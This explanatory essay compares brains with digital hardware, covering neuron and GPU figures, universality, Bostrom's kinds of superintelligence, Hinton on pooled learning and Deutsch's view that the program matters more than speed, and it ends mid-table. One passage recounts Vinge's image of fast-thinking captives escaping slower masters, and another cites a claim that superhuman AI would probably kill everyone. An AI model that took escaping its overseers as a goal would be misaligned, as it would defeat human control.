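# Could a machine outperform the brain, and how far does faster hardware take intelligence?

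## Brains, computers and what it means to outperform

The human brain and the digital computer both take in information, process it and produce a response, and people have compared the two since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Much of today's interest is in whether engineers could build a machine that thinks better than any person. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, including science and social skills. His definition leaves open the substrate, the physical material and machinery on which a computation runs, so a superintelligence could run on one computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory.

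### How a neuron works

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals and sometimes sends one of its own. Thousands of other neurons connect to it. Some raise the voltage across its outer membrane and others lower it, and the cell in effect adds up these changes. If the total crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike down a long fibre, the axon, to its junctions with other neurons, the synapses. Most synapses have a narrow gap that the pulse cannot cross, so the axon releases molecules that drift across and change the voltage of the next cell. A stronger synapse changes it more, and learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses.

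Neurons are slow and unreliable by an engineer's standards. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) reports that a neuron can fire at up to about 500 hertz (spikes per second) but averages 4 hertz, and that a spike reaching a synapse triggers neurotransmitter release only about 20% of the time. The slowness seems to save energy. Zahid Padamsey, a neuroscientist at Weill Cornell Medicine-Qatar, told the magazine that evolution favoured information per unit of energy over information per second, and on that measure the best firing rate is under 10 hertz. Estimates of the average rate vary, and *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, uses 0.7 hertz.

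Even the number of neurons in the human brain is disputed. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the usual figure of 86 billion to a count of four male brains. A second team used the same method on five female brains and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely concluded that the data support no range narrower than 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), who led the second team, still defends the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, and answered the complaint about sample size by stressing how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. The dispute matters little for a comparison with computers, because the gaps in speed run to factors of a million.

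### How a chip works

A transistor is a switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. A few transistors wired together make a logic gate, such as one that outputs a 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and gates can be combined into circuits that add and multiply. Gates take a moment to settle after their inputs change, so a regular electrical pulse, called a clock, sets when each circuit stores its result and begins the next step. Memory holds the numbers, and wires carry them between memory and the circuits.

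Most AI programs run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many small processors at once. Rubin, a current GPU from the American chip designer NVIDIA, has 336 billion transistors and 224 processors. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) gives its clock rate as 2.38 gigahertz, or 2.38 billion ticks a second, and its power draw as 1,800 or 2,300 watts, depending on the setting. In one tick, which lasts 0.42 billionths of a second, light travels about 13 centimetres and a spike in the fastest kind of axon travels about 50 nanometres, two or three times the width of the gap at a synapse.

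Clock rate is a poor guide to how long useful work takes, because the arithmetic circuits often have to wait for numbers to arrive. NVIDIA specifies 288 gigabytes of memory for Rubin and a reading speed of 19.2 terabytes a second. At that speed, the chip needs 15 milliseconds to read through its memory once, during which its clock ticks about 36 million times. Moving data also uses energy. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, a study of what artificial networks might borrow from neurons, cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times the energy of adding them. Chip designers reduce the problem by keeping a little fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits and a lot of slower memory further away. A brain has no such separation, because a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it.

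| | Human brain | NVIDIA Rubin GPU | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic parts | About 86 billion neurons (range 61–99 billion) | 336 billion transistors | Lent; Goriely; NVIDIA |
| Where memory sits | 100–1,000 trillion synapses | 288 gigabytes of main memory | Olin-Ammentorp; NVIDIA |
| Rate of operation | 0.7–4 hertz on average, ceiling about 500 hertz | 2.38 billion hertz | Olin-Ammentorp; Quanta Magazine; Chu and colleagues |
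| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second in the fastest axons | At most the speed of light, 300 million metres a second; about two-thirds of that in optical fibre, and less in the fine wires on a chip | Textbook values |
| Power | About 20 watts | 1,800–2,300 watts | Olin-Ammentorp; Chu and colleagues |

The size of the chip's speed advantage depends on which firing rate one picks. Its clock is about 5 million times faster than a neuron's maximum rate and 600 million times faster than an average rate of 4 hertz. A neuron also does more than a transistor. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has around 7,000 synapses, according to *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases*, a review of the brain's physical properties. Copying the way it combines their signals would take a great many transistors.

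### Serial speed, latency and throughput

"Fast" can mean several things. Serial speed is the number of steps a system can do per second when each step depends on the one before. Latency is the delay between starting an operation and having its result. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel.

A brain has low serial speed and high throughput. A chain of neurons, each waiting for the one before it, completes perhaps a few hundred steps a second. But all the neurons work at once, and multiplying Olin-Ammentorp's firing rate by his count of synapses gives between 70 and 700 trillion synaptic events a second. Chip throughput is usually measured in FLOP/s, floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) per second, and Rubin reaches 35 quadrillion at low precision. Neurons do not do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure for the brain in FLOP/s is a conversion,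 such as the 10^15 FLOP/s that *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts from the researcher Joe Carlsmith.

Engineers often have to trade one kind of speed for another. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a piece of text about as long as a short word, and the chip must read the model's stored numbers from memory for each one. If the operator groups requests from many users into a batch, a single reading serves them all. This raises throughput on the same chip with the same model. Olin-Ammentorp shows with measurements on 12 models that batching also lowers the energy per token, but worsens latency because each user waits longer between tokens. The human brain responds quickly and does not use batching.

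### Hardware and software

Hardware is the machinery that computes, and software is the program and stored knowledge that determine what it computes. A computer's software can be cleanly separated from its hardware. An AI model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the learned numbers in an artificial neural network, and anyone who has the file of weights can copy it, move it to a faster chip or restore it from a backup.

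Measurements show that speed depends on both the chip and the program running on it. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran the same language models on two clusters built from the same NVIDIA chip, the B300. With the smaller model, one cluster took 2.1 times as long as the other to produce its first token, which the researchers attributed to a development build of the program that runs the model. They also found a gap that no program could close. In a physics calculation that needs very precise arithmetic, the main routine ran 16 times slower on the B300 than on its predecessor, the B200, because the newer chip has only about a thirtieth of the older one's capacity for such arithmetic.

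Hardware and software are harder to separate in a brain. Learning strengthens and weakens synapses, and grows some connections while removing others, so what a person knows is part of the brain's physical structure. A language model typically learns its weights in training and then runs with them fixed. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain has no separate phases for training and running, and can use a new fact as soon as it learns it. The drawback is that nobody can copy a pianist's skill from one brain to another.

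The distinction between hardware and software is still somewhat useful for brains. Axons carry signals at much the same top speed in a chess master and a beginner, and that speed can fairly be called hardware. The pattern of connections that makes the master better at chess does the job that software does in a computer.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) also requires the behavior to have the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary does not qualify. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Human brain emulation is still a long way off. Researchers have full wiring maps of a tiny worm and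 of adult fruit flies, but none of a human brain.

### Universality

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing showed that a single machine, given suitable instructions, could do the work of any other computing machine. To imitate another machine, it stores a description of that machine and its program, then repeatedly works out what that machine would do next and does it. This property is called universality. A universal computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory.

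Both conditions matter a great deal in practice. A patient person with pencil and paper can follow any program, and so counts as universal. But at one operation a second, that person would need about 1.1 billion years to match what a Rubin chip can do in one second. Copying the contents of the chip's memory, at 3,000 bytes to the page, would fill 96 million pages. Universality determines what a machine can compute eventually, but not how long the computation takes or what it costs, and it does not supply the program.

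Universality extends to minds only if a computer can calculate whatever neurons do. Bostrom assumes it can, and he finds implausible Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that high-level thought relies on quantum states inside cells. The physicist David Deutsch makes the same assumption and bases much of his view of human and machine minds on universality.

### Four ways to outperform a brain

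A machine could outperform a person by thinking the same thoughts in less time, or by thinking more of them in parallel. It could also think better thoughts that no person would reach in practice. Or it could think no better than a person but cost less to run or last longer.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* names all of these except the cheap or durable machine, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains the terms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three to ways one baker can outdo another, which are making a cake faster, making more cakes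 or making better ones.

The guide argues that speeding up one mind helps more than adding more minds. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. A fast mind can also do a group's jobs one after another, without the work of keeping every member informed. But groups bring different knowledge and different approaches. The guide replies that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times, which seems right only if that mind has the range to come up with them. Large groups are also slow to respond. In 1998 Bostrom refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with it in real time.

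Speed cannot easily substitute for better thinking. Suppose a slow expert and a quick novice are looking for the same ten-step proof, and the rules allow 100 moves at each step. The expert can see that only two moves at each step are worth trying. That leaves 1,024 possible proofs, and at one a minute the expert finishes within about 17 hours. The novice can check a proof but cannot tell which moves are promising, so there are 100^10 possibilities to try. Even at a million a second, trying them all would take about 3 million years. A thousandfold speed-up, or a thousand novices sharing the work, would still leave about 3,000 years.

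If the proof has only three steps, the novice has a million possibilities to check and finishes in a second, while the expert may need eight minutes. The quick novice therefore wins on short problems and loses by a huge margin on long ones, though neither mind has changed. Comparing energy use can give a different result from comparing speed. The expert's brain uses about a third of a kilowatt-hour over 17 hours. A Rubin chip that found the ten-step proof in one hour would be 17 times faster, but at full power it would use nearly seven times as much energy.

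The example assumes that the novice never learns anything, and much of the debate about faster hardware is over whether that assumption is fair. Bostrom and others hold that engineered hardware can surpass the brain, because its parts are far faster and because people can enlarge, copy and back up machines in ways they cannot with brains. Deutsch and others answer that the program matters more than the speed, since faster hardware only does more of what the program already does. Still others doubt that engineers will easily outperform brain tissue, given how much it does on 20 watts.

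## The case that engineered hardware can surpass the brain

The argument that machines could outdo brains starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object, so physics permits at least one arrangement of matter that thinks as well as a person does. Evolution produced that arrangement under tight limits. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, the brain has to run on whatever food a person can find, and its cells are slow. Engineers face looser limits, so a machine with an equally good program ought to do better.

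AI Impacts (2022), a group that researches the future of AI, set out the premises one at a time and found a complication in the first. No single brain can do every job as well as the best person at that job, so one brain does not prove that one machine could. If a brain can hold only enough to master one career, a machine that could do every career would need far more storage and might cost far more. The group avoids this problem by considering all human brains together, since they can collectively do any job at human level and each job costs only one person's labour.

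The next premise is that brains are nowhere near the limit of possible intelligence. AI Impacts concedes that people already play perfect tic-tac-toe, and that no intellect could get much more value out of choosing lunch from a menu. There is more room to improve at Go, and even lunch can be chosen faster, but the group says it has not seen a careful accounting of how much room there is overall. Physics does leave plenty of room for more computation. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10^40 operations a second, though nobody has a design that comes close.

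The evidence for the limits on evolution is better. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* compares a honeybee with an elephant, whose brain is five million times larger. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross the elephant's brain. Evolution could not simply keep adding neurons, because a brain made of the same cells gets slower as it gets bigger. A machine made of something else would not necessarily slow down as much.

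Something can be physically possible and still be beyond anyone's power to make. AI Impacts gives the example of the exact motion of the water that went over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes, which happened but which nobody could reproduce. The group saw no comparable obstacle to building minds, and pointed out that AI programs could already recognise images and write human-like language. The evidence from existing programs is much stronger now. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists recent AI achievements including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

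An "equally good program" is still an assumption, and Deutsch and others think finding one is the hard part. If we grant that assumption for now, the question is what better hardware would add.

### Faster parts

The best-known list of hardware advantages comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces it in full. Bostrom puts a neuron's peak firing rate at 200 hertz and a microprocessor's clock rate at 2 gigahertz, which is ten million times higher.

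Faster parts would let a mind follow long chains of reasoning. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential steps, and perhaps only a few dozen. Parallel processing works well for recognising a face, but extra neurons don't help with calculating a comet's path moment by moment, because each step needs the answer to the one before. Bostrom suggests that a mind could do many tasks far more efficiently if it combined the brain's skill at recognising patterns with fast sequential processing.

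Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than a month on it every year. He also describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them and then design the next generation in less time. This would continue until something else slowed it, such as the time needed to build the machines.

A clock tick does much less than a spike, so Bostrom's ratio doesn't measure the speed of thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, try to allow for this difference in an online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?* They compare a transistor that switches a billion times a second with a neuron that fires a hundred times a second, and suppose that imitating one spike takes 1,000 transistor operations in sequence. The circuit could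 then imitate a million successive spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. At that pace, a year of thinking would take 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand steps cover only the information that a spike passes on. They don't include the work of deciding whether to fire, and they aren't an estimate of what it would take to simulate a neuron down to its chemistry. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no agreed figure for the work of deciding whether to fire, but would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand operations in series.

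The calculation is a good answer to the objection that neurons are too complicated to imitate quickly. It is much weaker as a claim about existing machines, because it counts only sequential steps and ignores how many circuits must work in parallel. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose hundreds of transistors per neuron. At 300 each, 86 billion neurons would need about 26 trillion transistors, as many as in 77 Rubin chips, not counting the circuits for at least 100 trillion synapses. Every neuron would also need its own circuit, always ready. The 10,000-fold speed-up therefore applies to a machine that nobody has built, since today's AI chips do not work that way.

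### Faster signals and more parts

Bostrom uses the gap between the speed of axons and the speed of light to work out how large a mind could be. Suppose that any two parts of it must be able to exchange a question and an answer within 10 milliseconds. The signal then has 5 milliseconds each way, in which the fastest axon, at 120 metres a second, carries it 60 centimetres. A brain that meets the condition can therefore be no bigger than a sphere 60 centimetres across, with a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom's limit for an electronic system is 6.1 × 10^17 cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. (That is a sphere roughly 1,050 kilometres across, which implies signals at 70% of the speed of light, as in optical fibre.)

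Slow signals constrain even a human brain, which takes up only about 1.3 litres, because most axons are much slower than the fastest ones. At 12 metres a second, the sphere shrinks to 6 centimetres across, which is narrower than a human brain.

Fast signals could let a machine be very large or think very fast, but not both. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a delay of 10 milliseconds would feel like nearly three hours. To meet Bostrom's condition relative to its own pace of thought, such a machine could be only about a metre across. A machine the size of a dwarf planet would be an enormous mind, but it would think no faster than a person whenever its distant parts had to exchange signals.

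Bostrom next considers the number of parts. A skull has room for only so many neurons, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse and draw on others by cable. He thinks the difference could matter a great deal, because human brains are only about three and a half times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have achieved far more. Sotala adds that studies have linked brain size to intelligence in rats, in humans and across species. But sperm whales have not developed science, although their brains, as Bostrom mentions, are five times the size of ours, so extra parts seem to help only if a brain is organised to use them.

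More parts do not automatically make a machine faster, either. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a job is split among 1,000 processors, the job runs just under 20 times faster. Even a million processors would not make it more than 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% must still run in sequence. The standard reply is that people use bigger machines for bigger problems, and that the share of the work that can be split usually grows with the problem. Sotala therefore expects extra parallel hardware to make a mind broader rather than quicker. Such a mind could follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations in each decision.

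### Memory and stamina

Human working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, has room for four or five items, so someone multiplying two four-digit numbers in their head tends to lose the early results before they are needed. Bostrom hopes that a mind with a larger working memory might also see at a glance complex relationships that people can only work through laboriously.

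Current AI partly supports the case that engineered hardware can surpass the brain. Genewein and colleagues note that language models can take in several books in seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. They also list tasks involving very long texts among those that today's models still do poorly, so a model that can take in a lot of text evidently can't always make good use of all of it.

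Long-term storage looks like a less important advantage. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, and one Rubin chip's memory holds 2,300 times as much. But a billion bits is only one bit for every 100,000 synapses, even on the lowest count of synapses, so the estimate probably reflects how little people retain more than how much a brain could hold. Bostrom doubts that people fill their memories in a lifetime, because they take in information so slowly. If he is right, more storage would be of little use to a person unless they could also read faster.

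The last hardware item on the list covers several different advantages. Neurons are noisy, so the brain needs several of them to represent one bit reliably, and a machine with more reliable parts could use fewer duplicates. Brains also tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades. Microprocessors have neither problem, according to Bostrom, although they have other faults. A scientist who never had to sleep or retire would spend a much smaller share of a career on training. Engineers could also connect millions of extra sensors to a machine, and some kinds of chip can be rewired for each new task.

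In 2014 Bostrom judged that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers. He based his case for machines surpassing the brain on how fast hardware was improving and how much further it could improve.

### Copying and editing

Sotala sorts the advantages of digital minds into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and freedom from human handicaps. Only the hardware advantages involve speed and size.

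A digital mind could improve itself by changing its own program. It could make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one differently, test them for a long time and delete those that got worse, a process no surgeon could carry out on a person. Bostrom similarly points out that a researcher could add neurons to one area of a brain emulation, or make the neurons there more excitable, and see what happened. Sotala also expects a digital mind to design new mental modules, each specialised for one kind of information. People have such modules for vision, which is why seeing feels easy and geometry does not. A mind with equally good modules for reading computer code might spot a flaw in a program as easily as we notice a face.

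Better algorithms can speed up computers more than better hardware does. Sotala cites a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. The case for machines therefore does not have to rest on hardware speed, although production planning is a far narrower task than thinking.

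A child needs two or three decades to become a productive adult, and begins without anything its parents learned. A copy of a digital mind can start work with everything the original knew, as soon as there is hardware to run it on. Copies that share a goal would also avoid much of the inefficiency of large human groups, where each member's effort makes little difference to the result, so everyone is tempted to leave the work to others. Minds without self-interest would not have this temptation. Digital minds could also share skills, though Bostrom warns that this requires a common format, which the first brain emulations would lack.

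The human handicaps are mostly biases. People often answer an easier question than the one they were asked, and they adopt beliefs because they are socially useful. Sotala thinks a machine could avoid or correct these biases. That depends on how the machine is programmed, however, and a program trained on human writing could easily pick them up.

Sotala acknowledges that his case depends on hardware continuing to improve and being plentiful enough to run many copies. Nearly everything else in it requires minds that are easy to understand and modify. Intelligence might turn out to be a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it, and improving a mind could then be slow even for the mind itself. He also considers the objection that companies and universities are already more powerful than any individual, so AI would just be more of the same. He replies that an organisation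 can add people to do more in parallel, but cannot make any of them think faster or give them a new mental module.

### Pooling what the copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues in the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital computers have an advantage unrelated to speed. The same model can run on any of them and outlast them all, so Hinton calls it immortal. This requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, because every chip has to carry out the same instructions in the same way.

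An analogue computer works with continuously varying quantities, such as voltages, and can use very little power. No two analogue devices are quite alike, but a device that learns could adapt to its own quirks and even exploit them. Hinton regards the brain as a computer of this kind. He calls this mortal computation because the learned connection strengths are useful only in the device that learned them, so the knowledge is lost when the device dies.

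A mortal computer can still teach a student, which observes the teacher's outputs and adjusts itself until its own are similar. Hinton describes this process, which also happens in schools, as slow and painful.

Identical digital copies of a neural network can share what they learn much faster than people can. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how to change its weights. The copies then average these changes, and all of them apply the average. For example, if one copy calculates that a certain weight should rise by 0.03, a second that it should fall by 0.01 and a third that it should rise by 0.01, all three raise it by 0.01. Each copy thus learns from data that only the others processed. This works because a given weight has the same function in every copy. Two people cannot share knowledge this way because no synapse in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other.

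Hinton adds that digital machines can learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, so that the machine can adjust all the weights together. He says backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analogue hardware. He concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

Geoffrey Hinton made this case in Cambridge in May 2023 (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he had once expected AI to become smarter by becoming more like the brain. The copies' ability to share what they learn changed his mind. According to Kalvapalle's (2024) report on his Nobel lecture, he now thinks digital intelligence is probably "just a better form of intelligence".

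Copies of a digital model can share information at a far higher bandwidth than people can. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits when they average their changes. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, puts the fastest rate at which people talk or read at 60 bits a second, so a trillion bits would take them more than 500 years. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, Hinton called digital minds millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information. But bit counts overstate the machines' advantage, because one sentence from a good teacher can convey a conclusion that took years to reach, while much of what the copies exchange consists of tiny and partly redundant adjustments.

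*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article on the Korean news site OhmyNews, objects that Hinton gives the public the wrong picture. He has compared AI copies to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. But the chatbot copies people talk to do not change their weights during use. They seem to remember a conversation because the system stores its text and adds it to the next request. The article also says that copies on different machines are not exactly identical, because chips and drivers round numbers differently, and raises the question of what would happen if one server's update would raise a weight that another's would lower.

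The objection about weights is right, and it limits Hinton's claim mostly to training, where the pooling does take place. The other two objections are weaker. Averaging is how the copies settle conflicting changes, and it doesn't require them to agree to the last decimal place. A more serious gap in the argument is that pooling lets a model learn from thousands of times more text than any person could read, but doesn't increase what the model learns from each page. A brain that learned far more from each page could still outperform the model in a field where there was little to read.

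### Six advantages that grow, and one that may not be an advantage

Genewein and colleagues bring many of these points together in a list of six advantages that digital intelligence has over biological intelligence:

- It can take in and put out information very quickly.
- It can think faster, or think more in parallel, when it gets more computing power.
- It can have a much larger working memory and memorise far more.
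- It can move from one computer to another, possibly while running.
- Its owner can copy it without loss, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restore it.
- Its copies can share experiences, and even raw weight changes, at high bandwidth.

The DeepMind researchers go further than Bostrom and Sotala by claiming that all six advantages grow with computing power. People benefit from faster computers too, but a faster computer does not enlarge anyone's working memory. The researchers estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware, grows about tenfold a year. Better hardware for the money multiplies it by only 1.5, higher spending by 2.5, and more efficient algorithms by about 3. On those figures, most of the growing advantage comes from buying more chips and writing better programs.

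The same researchers concede that digital machines have some disadvantages. Analogue computing could in principle use less energy, and a digital machine has to convert signals to or from digital form whenever it senses or acts on the physical world. Shared experience also has limits, because a record of what another agent did can mislead a learner that does not know why the agent did it.

They also take seriously an argument from Lawrence that slow communication may have made people smarter. He defines an "embodiment factor":

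embodiment factor = computing power / communication bandwidth

Lawrence assumes that a person has a computing power of about 10^18 FLOP/s and a bandwidth of about 100 bits a second, a ratio of 10^16. For a desktop computer of the time, with 10^10 FLOP/s and a connection of a billion bits a second, the ratio is about 10. The estimate for the brain is very rough, but with Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s the human ratio would still be 10^13. Lawrence compares a person to a Formula 1 car with tyres as narrow as a bicycle's, which has a great deal of power but can transfer hardly any of it to the road.

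He thinks people get round the problem by building detailed models of the world and of one another, so that a few bits can convey a lot. In his example, a man comes home to find his partner, whose mother has been seriously ill, sitting in silence. The man says nothing and goes to make her favourite hot drink. When she hears the kettle, she bursts into tears, because she understands that he knows. Almost no information has passed between them, and they inferred the rest from what they already knew about each other.

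According to Genewein and colleagues, Lawrence argues in later work that machines with fast connections may never need such models and so may never learn to form them. They reply that language models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human concepts, though they are unsure whether that is enough. Lawrence's argument plausibly explains why human thought took the form it did, but it is less convincing as a forecast because machines can face similar pressure from a different source. Genewein and colleagues describe training a language model as a form of compression, and having to fit a vast amount of text into a limited number of weights also pushes a model toward general patterns.

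### Better material or digital storage

Some of these advantages come from being digital rather than from being made of silicon. An analogue silicon computer whose chips each learned to exploit their own quirks would have fast parts, fast signals and plenty of room to grow, but its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed, because what each chip learned would depend on that chip's quirks. A digital computer built from parts as slow as neurons would think slowly, but its owners could still copy it, back it up, edit it and pool what the copies learned.

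| Advantage | What it depends on | Who lists it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast parts and fast signals | Substrate | Bostrom; Sotala; Genewein and colleagues |
| More parts, more memory, more sensors | Substrate | Bostrom; Sotala; Genewein and colleagues |
| Exact copies, restoring from a backup, moving to new hardware | Being digital | Bostrom; Sotala; Genewein and colleagues |
| Averaging weight changes | Being digital, with identical copies | Hinton; Genewein and colleagues |
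| Easy editing and testing | Being digital, with a program that someone understands | Bostrom; Sotala |
| Shared goals, new mental modules, fewer biases | The program | Bostrom; Sotala |

Hinton's argument would therefore still hold if chips turned out to think no faster than neurons, and Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation would still hold if the chips were analogue. Neither provides anything listed in the last row, and engineers can't get any of it by buying better hardware.

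Freedom from fatigue is hard to place in the table. Bostrom counts it as a hardware advantage because chips do not get tired, but a faithful emulation of a human brain would reproduce the brain's fatigue. Sotala describes two remedies. One is to edit the emulation so that it no longer tires, which requires understanding how fatigue works in the brain. The other is to save a copy while the emulated person is rested, then delete the tired version at the end of the day and restart from the copy. This would also erase whatever the person had learned since the copy was made.

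## The case that the program matters more than the speed

Faster hardware helps a mind only as far as its program can use it. The usual test case is a dog. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology, whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether the same was true of a dog's brain. He answered that even dogs could perform like geniuses if they ran the right program.

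In Bostrom's recipe, trainers teach 20 poodles the basic operations of Turing's universal machine. Coloured lights show each dog its input, and the dog responds by pushing with a paw. Someone then uploads the dogs' brains to an enormous computer, where they run up and down a virtual tape, following the instructions along its side. A bored dog makes mistakes, but 20 dogs won't all get bored at once, so the majority's answer counts and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program they run could be a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius's brain.

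The scheme works in principle, but the poodles perform only one operation a second, about as fast as a person with pencil and paper. On Carlsmith's figure for the brain, living dogs would need 32 million years to produce one second of the genius's thought. The computer would have to run simulated poodles 10^15 times faster than living ones to keep up with the genius, and it could simulate the genius directly with a minute fraction of the computation.

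The next day, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg replied in *Re: Genius dogs* (1997), distinguishing qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given time. Speeding up a mind raises only its quantitative intelligence, so an uploaded dog would still be a dog after living for millennia. He thought the dogs in the poodle computer were no more intelligent than the neurons in a brain, and that the intelligence lay at a higher level.

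Bostrom treated the dogs as hardware that can run any program, while Sandberg was thinking of the dog as a mind with its own program, which extra speed doesn't change. Sandberg separates speed from the program a little too sharply, however. The quick novice in the earlier example finds a three-step proof in a second, but at one possibility a minute, the same novice could need nearly two years. Someone who saw only the results might well conclude that the fast novice was cleverer.

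In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that the captives would surely find a way out within a few years of their own time. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than extra speed. Vinge found it hard to describe, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

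At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge also thought that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. His fast-thinking prisoner would reach that point in a day or two, so even a human mind might soon run out of uses for speed alone.

Nobody has run a dog's mind at high speed, and the example is persuasive mainly because everyone knows what dogs are like. It suggests that some programs gain little from speed, but the human program may not be one of them. Vinge's account of how people differ from animals is partly about speed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. But this speed came from a new way of working on problems, since human neurons are no faster than a dog's.

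### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch, who pioneered the theory of quantum computing, gives a more detailed account of what dogs lack in *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His example is a dog stuck in a bush. It has no concept of briefly making matters worse to get out, so it can only shake itself until it comes free, and a faster brain would only let it start shaking sooner.

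Deutsch's argument that machines will never be fundamentally more intelligent than people has four steps:

1. A brain is a universal computer, within the limits of its speed and memory.
2. Hardware can therefore differ only in speed and memory. Even if love or mathematical insight needed a special part of the brain, that part would only be receiving signals and sending others, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals could replace it.
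3. People can borrow speed and memory from machines. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. What separates one thinker from another is then the program and its knowledge. The human program can already create explanations of any kind, so no other program could reach ideas that people are inherently unable to understand.

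In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch concludes that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind as such". A reader quotes the full passage in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022). In that passage, Deutsch still expects machines to let people think faster and with more working memory, perhaps through add-ons for the brain.

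Another comment on Häggström's post quotes Elliot Temple, a writer who draws on Deutsch, on roughly how much speed would help on this view. Temple thinks that giving an artificial mind a processor 1,000 times as powerful as a brain would be about as good as having 1,000 people work on the problem. This is a large concession, because a rival with 1,000 extra researchers is a serious rival even if you could follow every idea they had.

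### What follows from universality

With a long enough tape, Bostrom's poodles are universal computers too and can compute anything a person can, but that does not make them our intellectual equals. Deutsch accepts that the difference is not in the hardware, and even guesses that an ape could run a human mind. His argument therefore needs a further claim, that the human program can explain anything, which does not follow from Turing's mathematics.

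Deutsch also told Patel that people do not use all their mental capacity and that most differences in ability between people come from software, but these claims need separate evidence.

| Claim | Does it follow from universality? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A person with enough time and paper can run any program | Yes | Mathematics has settled it |
| Hardware limits what a mind can eventually compute only through speed and memory | Yes, if a computer can calculate whatever neurons do | Physics and neuroscience |
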